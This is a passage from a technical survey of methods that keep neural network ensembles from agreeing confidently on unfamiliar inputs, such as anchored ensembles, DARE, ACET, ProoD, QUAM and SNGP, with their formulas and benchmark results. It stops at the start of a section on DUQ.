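Most of the measurements use inputs from another source, such as new photographs or new body styles. There is much less evidence on the other two meanings of "far from the data". The lander with a changed engine fits none of the three, because its inputs stay familiar and only the outcomes change.

| Situation | Where disagreement works | Where it fails | Evidence |
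|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme input values | Regression with unbounded outputs, if the members' slopes differ | Classifiers whose members all become certain of one class | Theorems and toy problems, few measurements on real tasks |
| Inputs from another source | Clearly different inputs, such as estate cars or SVHN after CIFAR-10 | Mild shifts, where it adds little to the members' own uncertainty, and the size of error bars | Many measurements, mostly on images |
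| Inputs close to familiar ones in feature space | Members whose features confuse different inputs | Inputs that every member maps onto the same class | Constructed images, and the spread in Fang and colleagues' detection rates |
| Familiar inputs with new outcomes | Only after the change leads to unfamiliar inputs | While the inputs still look ordinary | One simulated lander |

The theory predicts confident agreement most firmly for extreme input values, and the lack of measurements matters most there. A hospital or factory whose sensors can drift far outside their usual range can't rely on results from photographs, but it can test its ensemble directly by multiplying one sensor reading at a time by 10 or 100 and checking whether the members still agree.

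## Training methods against confident agreement

The usual training loss does nothing to keep ensemble members from agreeing confidently on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have tried adding terms to the loss to prevent this. Some act on the weights and need only the training data. Others need extra inputs, on which the members are trained to disagree or make uncertain predictions.

### Keeping the members' weights apart

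Suppose each member predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ stays close to zero in the training data. The training loss then hardly depends on $w_2$. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls $w_2$ towards zero in every member, so $x_2$ has little effect on their predictions and they agree even where $x_2$ is large.

Anchored ensembles, which Pearce, Zaki and colleagues proposed in 2018, replace the pull towards zero with a pull towards a random point $a_m$, drawn separately for each member. Member $m$ minimises

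$$\mathcal L(\theta_m)+\lambda\|\theta_m-a_m\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $\theta_m$ the member's weights. For a single weight with squared error, the minimum is at

$$w=\frac{s^2w^*+\lambda a}{s^2+\lambda},$$

where $w^*$ is the value that fits the data best and $s^2$ is the average square of the feature that $w$ multiplies. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $s^2=1$, the anchor contributes 1% of the result, so the members nearly agree on this weight. With $s^2=0.0001$ it contributes 99%, and each member keeps almost its own random value.

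In the same year, Osband and colleagues proposed randomised prior functions, which add the random part to the output instead. Member $m$ predicts $g_m(x)+\beta r_m(x)$, where $r_m$ is a fixed random network and training adjusts only $g_m$. At the training inputs $g_m$ learns to cancel $r_m$, but elsewhere the cancellation is usually incomplete, so a different part of $r_m$ remains in each member's prediction. A similar correction by He and colleagues makes an ensemble of infinitely wide networks match a Bayesian posterior.

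Along a ray, a random ReLU network grows linearly, as the trained network does. In the earlier example, the five members' slopes had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and all five predicted the same class with probability 0.89. If the prior functions add independent slopes with standard deviation 1, this probability falls to about 0.36. A prior function with bounded outputs would not have this effect, because the growing logits would eventually become much larger than its output.

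Repulsive ensembles, introduced by D'Angelo and Fortuin in 2021, make the members interact during training. Each step moves a member towards weights that fit the data and away from the other members:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\eta\left[\nabla\ln p(\theta_i\mid\text{data})-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_jk(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $k$ is a similarity that falls as two members' weights move apart. Members with very different weights can still compute the same function, so D'Angelo and Fortuin also consider repulsion between the members' functions. But this needs inputs at which to compare the functions.

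### Letting weights grow where the data allow it

Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE) reverse the usual advice to keep weights small. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, train each member separately to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\theta)-\lambda\,\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\ln\theta_k^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The second term rewards large weights. After every batch, the algorithm sets $\lambda$ to 1 if the training loss is at or below a threshold $\tau$, and to 0 if it is above. The weights therefore grow until the fit starts to suffer, then stop growing until the loss has recovered. When de Mathelin and colleagues left $\lambda$ at 1 throughout, the loss exploded. They set $\tau$ 25% above an ordinary ensemble's validation loss.

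Their theory covers linear models whose weights vary independently around the true values $\theta_k^*$, as widely as the threshold permits. The variance of weight $k$ is then

$$\sigma_k^2=\max\left(\frac{C}{s_k^2}-\theta_k^{*2},\,0\right),$$

where $C$ grows with the threshold. Take $C=0.02$ and two features, one with $s_1^2=1$ and $\theta_1^*=1$, the other with $s_2^2=0.01$ and $\theta_2^*=0$. The first weight doesn't vary at all, and the second has a variance of 2. At a typical training value of $x_2=0.1$ the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.14, and at $x_2=3$ it is 4.2.

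The members therefore disagree when an input strongly activates units that the training data barely activate. An unfamiliar input that activates only the same units as the training data, as under feature collapse, causes no extra disagreement.

De Mathelin and colleagues compared DARE with several other ensembles. In the regression tests, five small networks counted vehicles in traffic camera images, using features from a pretrained ResNet50. The shifted images were taken by new cameras, with a bus blocking the view, or with water drops on the lens. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on these images (lower is better) and, for classifiers, the AUROC for detecting inputs from another dataset.

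| Ensemble | New cameras | Bus | Water drops | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | AUROC, Fashion-MNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.04 | 3.66 | 2.25 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| Anchored | 6.03 | 3.86 | 2.25 | 0.910 | 0.687 |
| Repulsive | 5.05 | 3.67 | 2.22 | 0.912 | 0.709 |
| Ordinary, squared error | – | – | – | 0.859 | 0.930 |
| DARE | 3.64 | 2.99 | 2.33 | 0.926 | 0.974 |

Anchoring changed almost nothing, although it had nearly removed the region of false agreement in Ulmer and Cinà's Two Moons plots. One likely reason is that de Mathelin and colleagues chose its settings by validation on familiar data, as its inventors recommend. Scores on familiar data do not improve when ensemble members disagree elsewhere, so this procedure tends to select settings that produce little disagreement there. On MNIST, the anchored ensemble's gain of 0.06 is no larger than the standard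 deviation between repeated runs, and the repulsive ensemble's gain of 0.08 is only slightly larger.

DARE helped most with new cameras and buses, but it did somewhat worse on familiar images, where its negative log-likelihood rose from 1.03 to 1.18 in the camera experiment. DARE didn't improve the likelihood for images with water drops.

Weight growth explains less of DARE's classification results than it seems to. DARE initially failed on classifiers because softmax turns large outputs into high confidence. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore removed the softmax, trained with squared error, and measured uncertainty by the distance of the outputs from a vector with 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. An output of 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine gives that class a softmax probability of 0.9996, but it lies 9 units from that vector, so it counts as highly uncertain.

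An ordinary ensemble with the same loss and score reached 0.930 on MNIST, so the loss and score account for most of the improvement from 0.627. On SVHN, changing them alone lowered the result, but weight growth more than made up for the drop. DARE scored 0.827 at telling CIFAR-10 from the more similar CIFAR-100, below the ordinary ensemble's 0.864. The CIFAR-10 experiments used one pretrained network with several fully connected heads, because DARE works poorly with convolutional layers, which have fewer weights to enlarge.

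The same group then applied this idea to a distribution over weights. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, argue that weight decay, small starting weights and tuning on familiar data confine ordinary ensembles to a small part of the set of networks that fit the data. They centre a distribution $q$ on the weights of a network with low training loss, and learn its width in each direction by minimising

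$$\mathbb E_{q}[\mathcal L(w)]-\lambda H[q],$$

where $H[q]$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution widens. For a linear model with squared error and independent Gaussian weights, the part of this objective that depends on the standard deviations $\sigma_k$ is

$$\sum_k\left(s_k^2\sigma_k^2-\lambda\ln\sigma_k\right).$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma_k^2=\lambda/(2s_k^2)$. So, as in DARE, the weights spread most where the training data activate the network least.

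On the Two Moons dataset, the method was uncertain in areas without data where an ordinary ensemble was confident. It also ranked in the top three in every configuration of a detection benchmark with more than thirty competing methods.

When training pushes the networks to differ outside the data, how quickly uncertainty rises there depends on an assumption about how fast the true function can change. Without that assumption, uncertainty jumps as soon as an input leaves the training region. Clipping the weights limits how steep the sampled networks can be, so uncertainty rises more gradually. The training data can't determine whether the sudden or the gradual rise is right.

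### Disagreement on extra inputs

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train members to fit the same labels but to differ on a set of unlabelled OOD inputs. They train the first member normally. The second minimises its training loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty, which for two classes at an unlabelled input is

$$-\ln\big(p_1(A)\,p_2(B)+p_1(B)\,p_2(A)\big).$$

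The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the members' predictions, one from each, would differ. Pagliardini and colleagues train the members in sequence because training them together was unstable.

In the earlier example with two conflicting features, the simple feature indicates A at the input $(1,0)$ and the complex one indicates B. A first member that relies on the simple feature gives A a probability of 0.998. The penalty is 5.3 if the second member also relies on the simple feature, 0.69 if it is unsure, and 0.005 if it relies on the complex feature and predicts B. All three options have the same training loss, so even a small $\alpha$ is enough to make the second member rely on the complex feature. The average probability of A at $(1,0)$ is then 0.5.

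The method also has a justification in terms of worst-case error. If the correct labelling is among the functions that fit the training data, then the first member's error on the new inputs can't exceed its largest possible disagreement with any of those functions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(h_1,h_{\text{true}})\le\max_{h\ \text{fits the data}}\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(h_1,h).$$

Training the second member is an approximate search for this maximum. In a two-dimensional test with a simple and a complex feature, the second member learned the complex boundary, and the pair was uncertain wherever the two boundaries implied different classes.

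The result depends heavily on the unlabelled inputs. If they include ordinary images of the training classes, the penalty pushes the second member to mislabel those too. The second member can also satisfy the penalty without learning anything useful if the inputs never put the simple feature in conflict with the complex ones. With two classes, adding more members has limited benefit, because wherever the first two confidently disagree, a third has to agree with one of them or be unsure.

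*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), known as DivDis, uses unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be deployed. It trains several prediction heads to fit the training labels while making statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled data, then picks one head using a few labelled examples from that setting. Independence differs from disagreement, because two heads that always gave opposite answers would be perfectly predictable from each other.

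If each head predicts two classes equally often, two independent heads still agree on half of the inputs, and five all agree on about 6%. The method therefore doesn't rule out confident agreement on any particular input. It is meant to find a head that transfers well, and its accuracy gains were largest on datasets whose labels fit several different features. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, it wasn't evaluated for uncertainty.

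Some methods generate the extra inputs. MOD, by Jain and colleagues, rewards a spread of predictions on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. In the comparison by de Mathelin and colleagues, it did no better than an ordinary ensemble on the camera images and slightly worse at telling Fashion-MNIST from MNIST. Uniform random points in a high-dimensional space look nothing like photographs, so the disagreement may not carry over to the inputs users encounter.

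Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, use blurred copies of the training images instead. They chose blur after testing five separately trained networks on satellite images altered in different ways. Average predictive entropy was 0.08 on the originals, 0.10 after a 90-degree rotation and 0.75 after heavy blur, which removes texture but keeps the coarse layout.

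To save compute, their ensembles attach five small heads to each frozen network. The networks are spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by pulses over time. During training, 30% of the images in a batch are blurred, and the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}-0.3\,I_{\text{blurred}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}$ is the heads' average cross-entropy on the clean images and $I_{\text{blurred}}$ is their mutual information on the blurred ones. The table compares three networks with five heads each against an ordinary ensemble of five full networks. Spikformer is a spiking transformer. The false positive rates again use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

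| Network, test images and score | Measure | Five full networks | Heads, ordinary training | Heads, trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer, UCM aerial images, largest probability | AUROC | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| | False positive rate | 23.7% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| Spikformer, UCM aerial images, mutual information | AUROC | 0.952 | 0.933 | 0.960 |
| | False positive rate | 22.4% | 33.8% | 25.8% |
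| ResNet19, satellite images of similar classes, mutual information | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.906 |
| | False positive rate | 31.2% | 36.0% | 39.5% |

Training the heads to disagree raised the AUROC in all three comparisons, used about 40% less compute than five full networks, and left accuracy on familiar images almost unchanged. But in the last comparison, it also increased the number of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar at the fixed threshold. Every test set contained images of land seen from above, so we can't tell whether disagreement learned from blur extends to other kinds of images, such as a photograph of a dog. Heads trained this way will also tend to raise false alarms on familiar scenes that are merely out of focus, such as a slightly blurred forest.

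### Training on unused features

Morwani and colleagues make ensemble members differ without using extra inputs, by removing the features that the first network relied on before training the second. Their method, OrthoP, finds the main directions of the first network's first-layer weights after training, removes those directions from every input, and trains the second network on what remains. The ensemble averages the two networks' logits. For data that meet the conditions of their theorem on simplicity bias, they prove that the first network depends only on the simple coordinate and the second only on the others.

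On real images, OrthoP only partly separated the heads. When a second head was trained with OrthoP on frozen ResNet-50 features, the correlation between its logits and the first head's within each class was 91% on ten-class Imagenette, 94% on Waterbirds and 79% on the MNIST-CIFAR images, compared with more than 99% for independently trained heads. The second head also didn't repeat a larger share of the first head's mistakes, which rose from 2.9% to 14.5% on Waterbirds, for example.

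The OrthoP ensemble was more accurate than an ordinary pair when Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the features. They didn't test whether it detects unfamiliar images. The two heads will probably agree on many of these images because their logits still correlate at 91%. The second head also can't recover information that the frozen network discarded.

### What forced diversity costs

Training ensemble members to differ can make them worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers with penalties that encourage or discourage differences between the members' predictions on the training data. Encouraging differences helped ensembles of small networks such as ResNet-8 but harmed ensembles of larger ones such as ResNet-18. Discouraging differences between large networks often did no harm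 and sometimes helped.

They explain this by splitting the ensemble's loss into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average member loss}-\text{diversity}.$$

More diversity lowers the ensemble's loss only if the average member loss rises by less than the diversity does. Suppose all five members give the correct class a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.010. If one of them drops to 0.6, diversity rises from 0 to 0.018, but the average member loss rises to 0.110, so the ensemble's loss rises to 0.092. The other four can't make up for this, because their probabilities can't go much above 0.99. When the members are unsure, some can go up while others go down. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.5, so the ensemble's loss is the same as if all five members had given 0.5. Large networks are confident and correct on most of their training images, so making the members disagree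 on those images raises the ensemble's loss.

Varying the architecture or the training procedure avoids this drawback, and Abe and colleagues found that it helped slightly. But across more than 1,000 ensembles built from 304 networks, using stronger members helped far more, even though they differ less from one another.

Methods that reward disagreement on the training data can reduce accuracy, which is a serious objection to them. Negative correlation, for example, penalises ensemble members for making similar errors on that data. In the comparison by de Mathelin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.2% to 86.1%.

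The objection is weaker against methods that reward disagreement only on inputs other than the training images, since these don't directly penalise confident, correct predictions. Abe and colleagues don't cover methods that spread members' weights or features apart. They list *Agree to Disagree* among methods that have shown benefits only in small networks, so its value for large ones has yet to be shown.

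Their criterion is also the quality of the averaged predictions. Someone who mainly wants to detect unfamiliar inputs might accept slightly lower accuracy for better detection. On Fashion-MNIST, DARE improved detection but lost 2 points of accuracy.

### Low confidence on outliers

Another approach leaves the members' agreement alone and makes them agree on "unsure". Hein and colleagues, whose theorem shows that ReLU networks become certain far from the data, proposed two ways to train a network on noise images $z$ as well as on the labelled data. Both add a penalty on the network's log confidence:

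$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_k\,\ln p_k(u)\Big].$$

The penalty is lowest when all classes get equal probability. In confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), $\epsilon$ is zero, so the penalty applies to the noise images themselves. In adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), $\epsilon$ is 0.3. For each noise image, 40 gradient steps search within distance $\epsilon$ for the version that makes the network most confident, and the penalty applies to that version. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, half were uniform noise, and all were blurred. The table gives the average confidence of single networks trained on CIFAR-10.

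| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| SVHN | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Training on noise also lowered confidence on SVHN's street numbers, which the networks never saw in training, but it had no effect on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like the training set. Similarly, ACET cut the MNIST networks' confidence on clothing from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters only from 82% to 75%.

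ACET also lowered confidence on images that were scaled up until the network was certain and then clipped back to valid pixel values. The share of these images with confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50% for SVHN.

Hein and colleagues didn't test ensembles, but the way the penalty works suggests that members trained on the same noise would all be unsure about similar inputs. Predictive entropy would be high on those inputs, but mutual information would be low. The members would also stay confident on the same inputs where the training fails. If every member is 76% confident on CIFAR-100 images, the training hasn't helped the ensemble there.

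Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, add a guarantee. Their model, ProoD, combines a normal classifier with a smaller network that estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an input is familiar:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big).$$

If the input is certain to be unfamiliar, every class gets a probability of $1/K$, whatever the classifier predicts. The confidence therefore cannot exceed $p(i\mid x)+\frac1K(1-p(i\mid x))$, where $p(i\mid x)$ is the probability that the input is familiar. With ten classes and $p(i\mid x)=0.2$, the maximum is 0.28.

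Meinke and colleagues first train the small network on familiar images and outliers. For each outlier, they compute an upper bound on the network's output over all images whose pixels differ from the outlier's by at most 0.01, and penalise that bound. They then freeze the small network and train the classifier inside the combined formula, with a term that favours equal class probabilities on the outliers.

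Requiring all the weights of the small network's last layer to be negative also removes the certainty at extreme inputs, which ACET leaves in place. The ReLU units feeding that layer can't output negative values, and along a ray their outputs grow in proportion to the distance unless they all level off, which didn't happen in any case Meinke and colleagues checked. As these outputs grow, the small network's logit goes to minus infinity, $p(i\mid x)$ goes to zero, and the confidence tends to $1/K$.

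An ensemble could use a single small network of this kind for all its members. Averaging their predictions gives

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\bar p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big),$$

so the averaged prediction keeps the same guarantee even if all the classifiers confidently agree on a wrong class.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD was as accurate as an ordinary network (95.0%) and detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with the ordinary network's 0.938. When an adversary could change each pixel of the SVHN images by up to 0.01, the ordinary network's AUROC fell to 0.003, while ProoD's provably stays above 0.53, which is only a little better than chance. An ACET network that Meinke and colleagues retrained for the comparison detected unaltered SVHN images even better, at 0.993, but its AUROC fell to 0.046 under a stronger attack than the original tests had used. For CIFAR-100 classifiers,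 ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on SVHN was 0.20.

The choice of outliers matters as much here as for the methods that train members to disagree. With OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs, as the outliers, none of the methods compared could distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 well. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.777 under ordinary training and 0.766 with ProoD. Results were better when the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. But both CIFAR datasets were drawn from that collection, so the outliers probably resembled the test images more closely than a user's outliers would resemble the unfamiliar inputs that occur in practice.

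### Searching for a model that disagrees

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) leaves training unchanged and does its extra work when a new input arrives. The method, QUAM, starts from a trained network with weights $\hat w$ and searches for other weights that fit the training data about as well but give a different prediction at the new input $x$:

$$\max_w\ D\big(p(\cdot\mid x,\hat w),\,p(\cdot\mid x,w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L(w)\le\mathcal L(\hat w)+\gamma.$$

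Here $D$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\gamma$ is the permitted loss of fit. If the search finds such a network, the data don't determine the answer at $x$, even if all ensemble members agree on it.

In the example with two conflicting features, the search can move all the weight to the complex feature without changing the training loss. The resulting network gives B a probability of 0.998 at $(1,0)$, where the ensemble members all confidently predict A. At a training input of class A, both features indicate A, so any network that predicts another class there must fit the data worse.

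QUAM outperformed earlier methods on large image benchmarks. It can also estimate the uncertainty of a single existing network, including one that somebody else trained. However, it needs a lot of computation because it runs a separate search for each new input. Restricting the search to some of the weights reduces the computation, but the search could then miss a network that disagrees.

A flexible enough network can usually fit the training data and still give any chosen answer at one additional point, by changing its output sharply only near that point. An unlimited search would therefore make almost every input look uncertain, including familiar inputs that are not in the training set. The result is informative only if something keeps the search from finding such networks, such as the value of $\gamma$, the number of steps, or a limit on how fast the function can change between nearby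 inputs.

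## Models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data

Training can push ensemble members apart or make them unsure on chosen outliers, but they still compute their confidence without measuring how far an input is from the training data. One alternative is a single network whose uncertainty rises with that distance. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this property distance awareness in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. An ordinary classifier lacks it because each logit is an inner product between the feature vector and a class's weights, so its confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) adds that ensembling may not fix this, since an ensemble inherits the confidence that all its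 members have far from the data.

The training data contain no information about labels outside their own domain, so the argument for being unsure there assumes the worst case, in which the true label is always the one that gives the model the highest loss. With two classes, giving A a probability of 0.99 produces a Brier score of 1.96 if the label is B, while an even split produces 0.5 either way. The prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is the mixture that ProoD computes, which moves from the classifier's own probabilities to an even split as the input becomes less likely to come from the training domain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. If a classifier trained to recognize trucks is given a pickup truck, "truck" is a better answer than an even split.

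### Two requirements

A network is distance-aware if its last layer becomes less certain as a feature vector moves away from those of the training data, and if its feature map keeps distant inputs apart. Without the second property, feature collapse can give an unfamiliar input a feature vector close to those of the training data, and the last layer can't distinguish it from familiar inputs.

The 2022 paper shows on Two Moons that neither property is enough alone. With an ordinary last layer, constraining the feature map improved the features, but the network stayed confident far from the data. With a Gaussian process as the last layer and an unconstrained feature map, the network was still confident near the unfamiliar test points, because their features overlapped with familiar ones. Only the network with both properties had low confidence away from the training data.

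The definition of distance also matters. Liu and colleagues formally define it as the average squared distance to the training inputs. If half of the data lie at $(2,0)$ and half at $(-2,0)$, this average is 4 at the empty midpoint and 8 at either cluster, so the midpoint counts as closer to the data than the training points do. The distance to the nearest training input avoids this problem because it is 2 at the midpoint and zero at the clusters.

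### Last layers that become unsure

A radial basis function network is the simplest classifier with a distance-aware output. Its logits are

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l a_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2},$$

where the centres $x_l$ are training inputs. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest centre, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l|a_{kl}-a_{jl}|$ over all pairs of classes. No exponential exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, so no two logits differ by more than $Ae^{-\gamma r^2}$, and every class probability satisfies

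$$p_k(x)\le\frac1K\exp\!\big(Ae^{-\gamma r^2}\big).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=20$, no class can get more than 0.144 at a distance of 2, or more than 0.1003 at a distance of 3. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance beyond which every probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$:

$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

In this example, the distance is 2.31 for $\epsilon=0.01$. Several such networks would also agree far from the data, but they would predict an even split between the classes, so their uncertainty would show up as high predictive entropy.

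Liu and colleagues note that Gaussian processes tend to generalise poorly when applied directly to high-dimensional inputs with the usual measures of similarity. They therefore put the distance-aware layer on top of a deep network.

A trained ReLU network can also be given an even split as its limit. Gaussian uncertainty over the weights only brings confidence down to some constant below 1, because the variance of the logits grows quadratically along a ray. Kristiadi and colleagues remove the remaining confidence by adding the variance of infinitely many extra ReLU units, with kinks at regular intervals all the way out. In one dimension, a unit with its kink at $c$ outputs $x-c$ beyond $c$. If the units have independent random weights with variance $s^2$ per unit of length, the variance at $x$ is

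$$s^2\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{s^2x^3}{3}.$$

The variance grows cubically because more units switch on as $x$ grows. With several input features, the method averages this variance over them.

The earlier example with a mean slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 shows the effect. The table uses the same approximation as before and adds a variance of $0.01\alpha^3$.

| Scale $\alpha$ | Probability of A, Gaussian weights | Probability of A, with the extra units |
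|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under the same approximations, the probability of every class tends to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$. This convergence can be slow, because the corrected logit shrinks only like $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The extra variance grows with distance from the origin, which the method places at the centre of the data, so an empty gap between clusters near the centre gets almost none.

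Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the same construction to the hidden layers and tune the size of the extra variance in each layer so that it has an effect at ordinary distances. The table gives false positive rates, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
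| Deep ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| The same with extra units, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
| The same with extra units, tuned on noise images too | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

The ensemble did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The extra units helped most on MNIST, but the CIFAR-100 network still classified nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images as familiar. Tuning on noise improved detection in every case but made the model's confidence on familiar images slightly less accurate.

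### Keeping distances in the feature map

A feature map $h$ preserves distances if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for any two inputs,

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The two-sided Lipschitz condition limits how much a model can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs when it maps them to features. The lower bound prevents collapse, where different inputs get the same features. The upper bound stops tiny changes to the input from moving the features a long way.

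Spectral normalisation puts an upper bound on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. During training, the algorithm estimates each matrix's largest singular value and, if it exceeds a cap $c$, scales the whole matrix down so that this value equals $c$. With $c=0.9$, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.5 becomes one that multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.15. The second direction now shrinks more than before, so spectral normalisation alone doesn't prevent collapse and could even encourage it.

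The lower bound comes from residual connections. Suppose a block computes $h(x)=x+g(x)$, where $g$ changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance. By the triangle inequality,

$$(1-c)\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+c)\|x-x'\|.$$

If $c$ is below 1, the block can't map two different inputs to the same point. This may be why, in the earlier tests, spectral normalisation barely helped VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

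The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the blocks' constants multiply. Ten blocks with $c=0.5$ can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,024 or stretch it by a factor of 58. With $c=0.1$ these factors fall to 2.9 and 2.6, but each block can then change its input only slightly. If $c$ is 1 or more, the lower bound disappears.

Layers that reduce the number of dimensions also break the condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while the last layer of a Wide ResNet receives 640 features. A continuous map into a space with fewer dimensions cannot keep all inputs apart, so some different images must have the same features. The condition can still hold on a smaller set, such as images that resemble photographs, and Liu and colleagues state it for the "data manifold", the part of input space where data occur. But unfamiliar inputs may lie outside that set.

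### SNGP step by step

Liu and colleagues introduced the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) in 2020. It is a residual network with spectral normalisation and an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer. In the Gaussian process, the similarity between two inputs with feature vectors $h$ and $h'$ is $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$. An exact version would have to compare every pair of training examples, so SNGP approximates it in four steps.

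1. During training, cap the largest singular values of the hidden weight matrices, as above.

2. Turn the feature vector $h$ into $D$ random Fourier features,

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac2D}\,\cos(-Wh+b),$$

where the entries of $W$ are standard normal, those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. The inner product $\Phi(h)^\top\Phi(h')$ is then approximately $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$. The logit for class $k$ is $\Phi(h)^\top\beta_k$, and the weights $\beta_k$ are trained with cross-entropy together with the rest of the network, under a standard normal prior.

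3. Compute the covariance of each $\beta_k$ with a Laplace approximation:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. Each example makes the weights more certain in its own direction $\Phi_i$.

4. For a new input, compute the variance $v_k=\Phi^\top\Sigma_k\Phi$ and shrink the logit $m_k$ to

$$\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{1+\frac\pi8v_k}}.$$

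This is the correction used above for Gaussian weights, and it needs only one pass through the network. One can instead sample from the distribution of $\beta_k$.

Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, and a single logit difference, A minus B. Its 1,000 training examples of A all have the same feature vector, and those of B lie far away in feature space. Under the standard normal prior, the trained logit difference at A's vector is 5.25, which gives A a probability of 0.995. The sum in step 3 is 5.2, so the variance at that vector is $1/6.2=0.16$.

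| Distance from A's feature vector | Similarity | Logit difference | Variance | After the adjustment | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 5.14 | 0.19 | 4.96 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

In this example, the model's confidence drops mainly because the logit itself shrinks as the similarity falls. The variance can't exceed 1, so the adjustment never divides the logit by more than 1.18. With an ordinary last layer, the logit could keep growing as the features moved away from the boundary.

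According to Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, the random-feature approximation may make the uncertainty converge to zero as the dataset grows. This would happen because there are only $D$ directions to learn about. Suppose $D=1{,}000$, $p(1-p)$ averages 0.05, and the training examples cover all the directions evenly. With 50,000 examples, the variance is about 0.29 at every input. With five million, it is about 0.004, even for inputs unlike any training example.

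### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods also need only one network. They differ in how they measure distance in feature space.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns one centroid $e_k$ per class and scores an input by its closeness to each:

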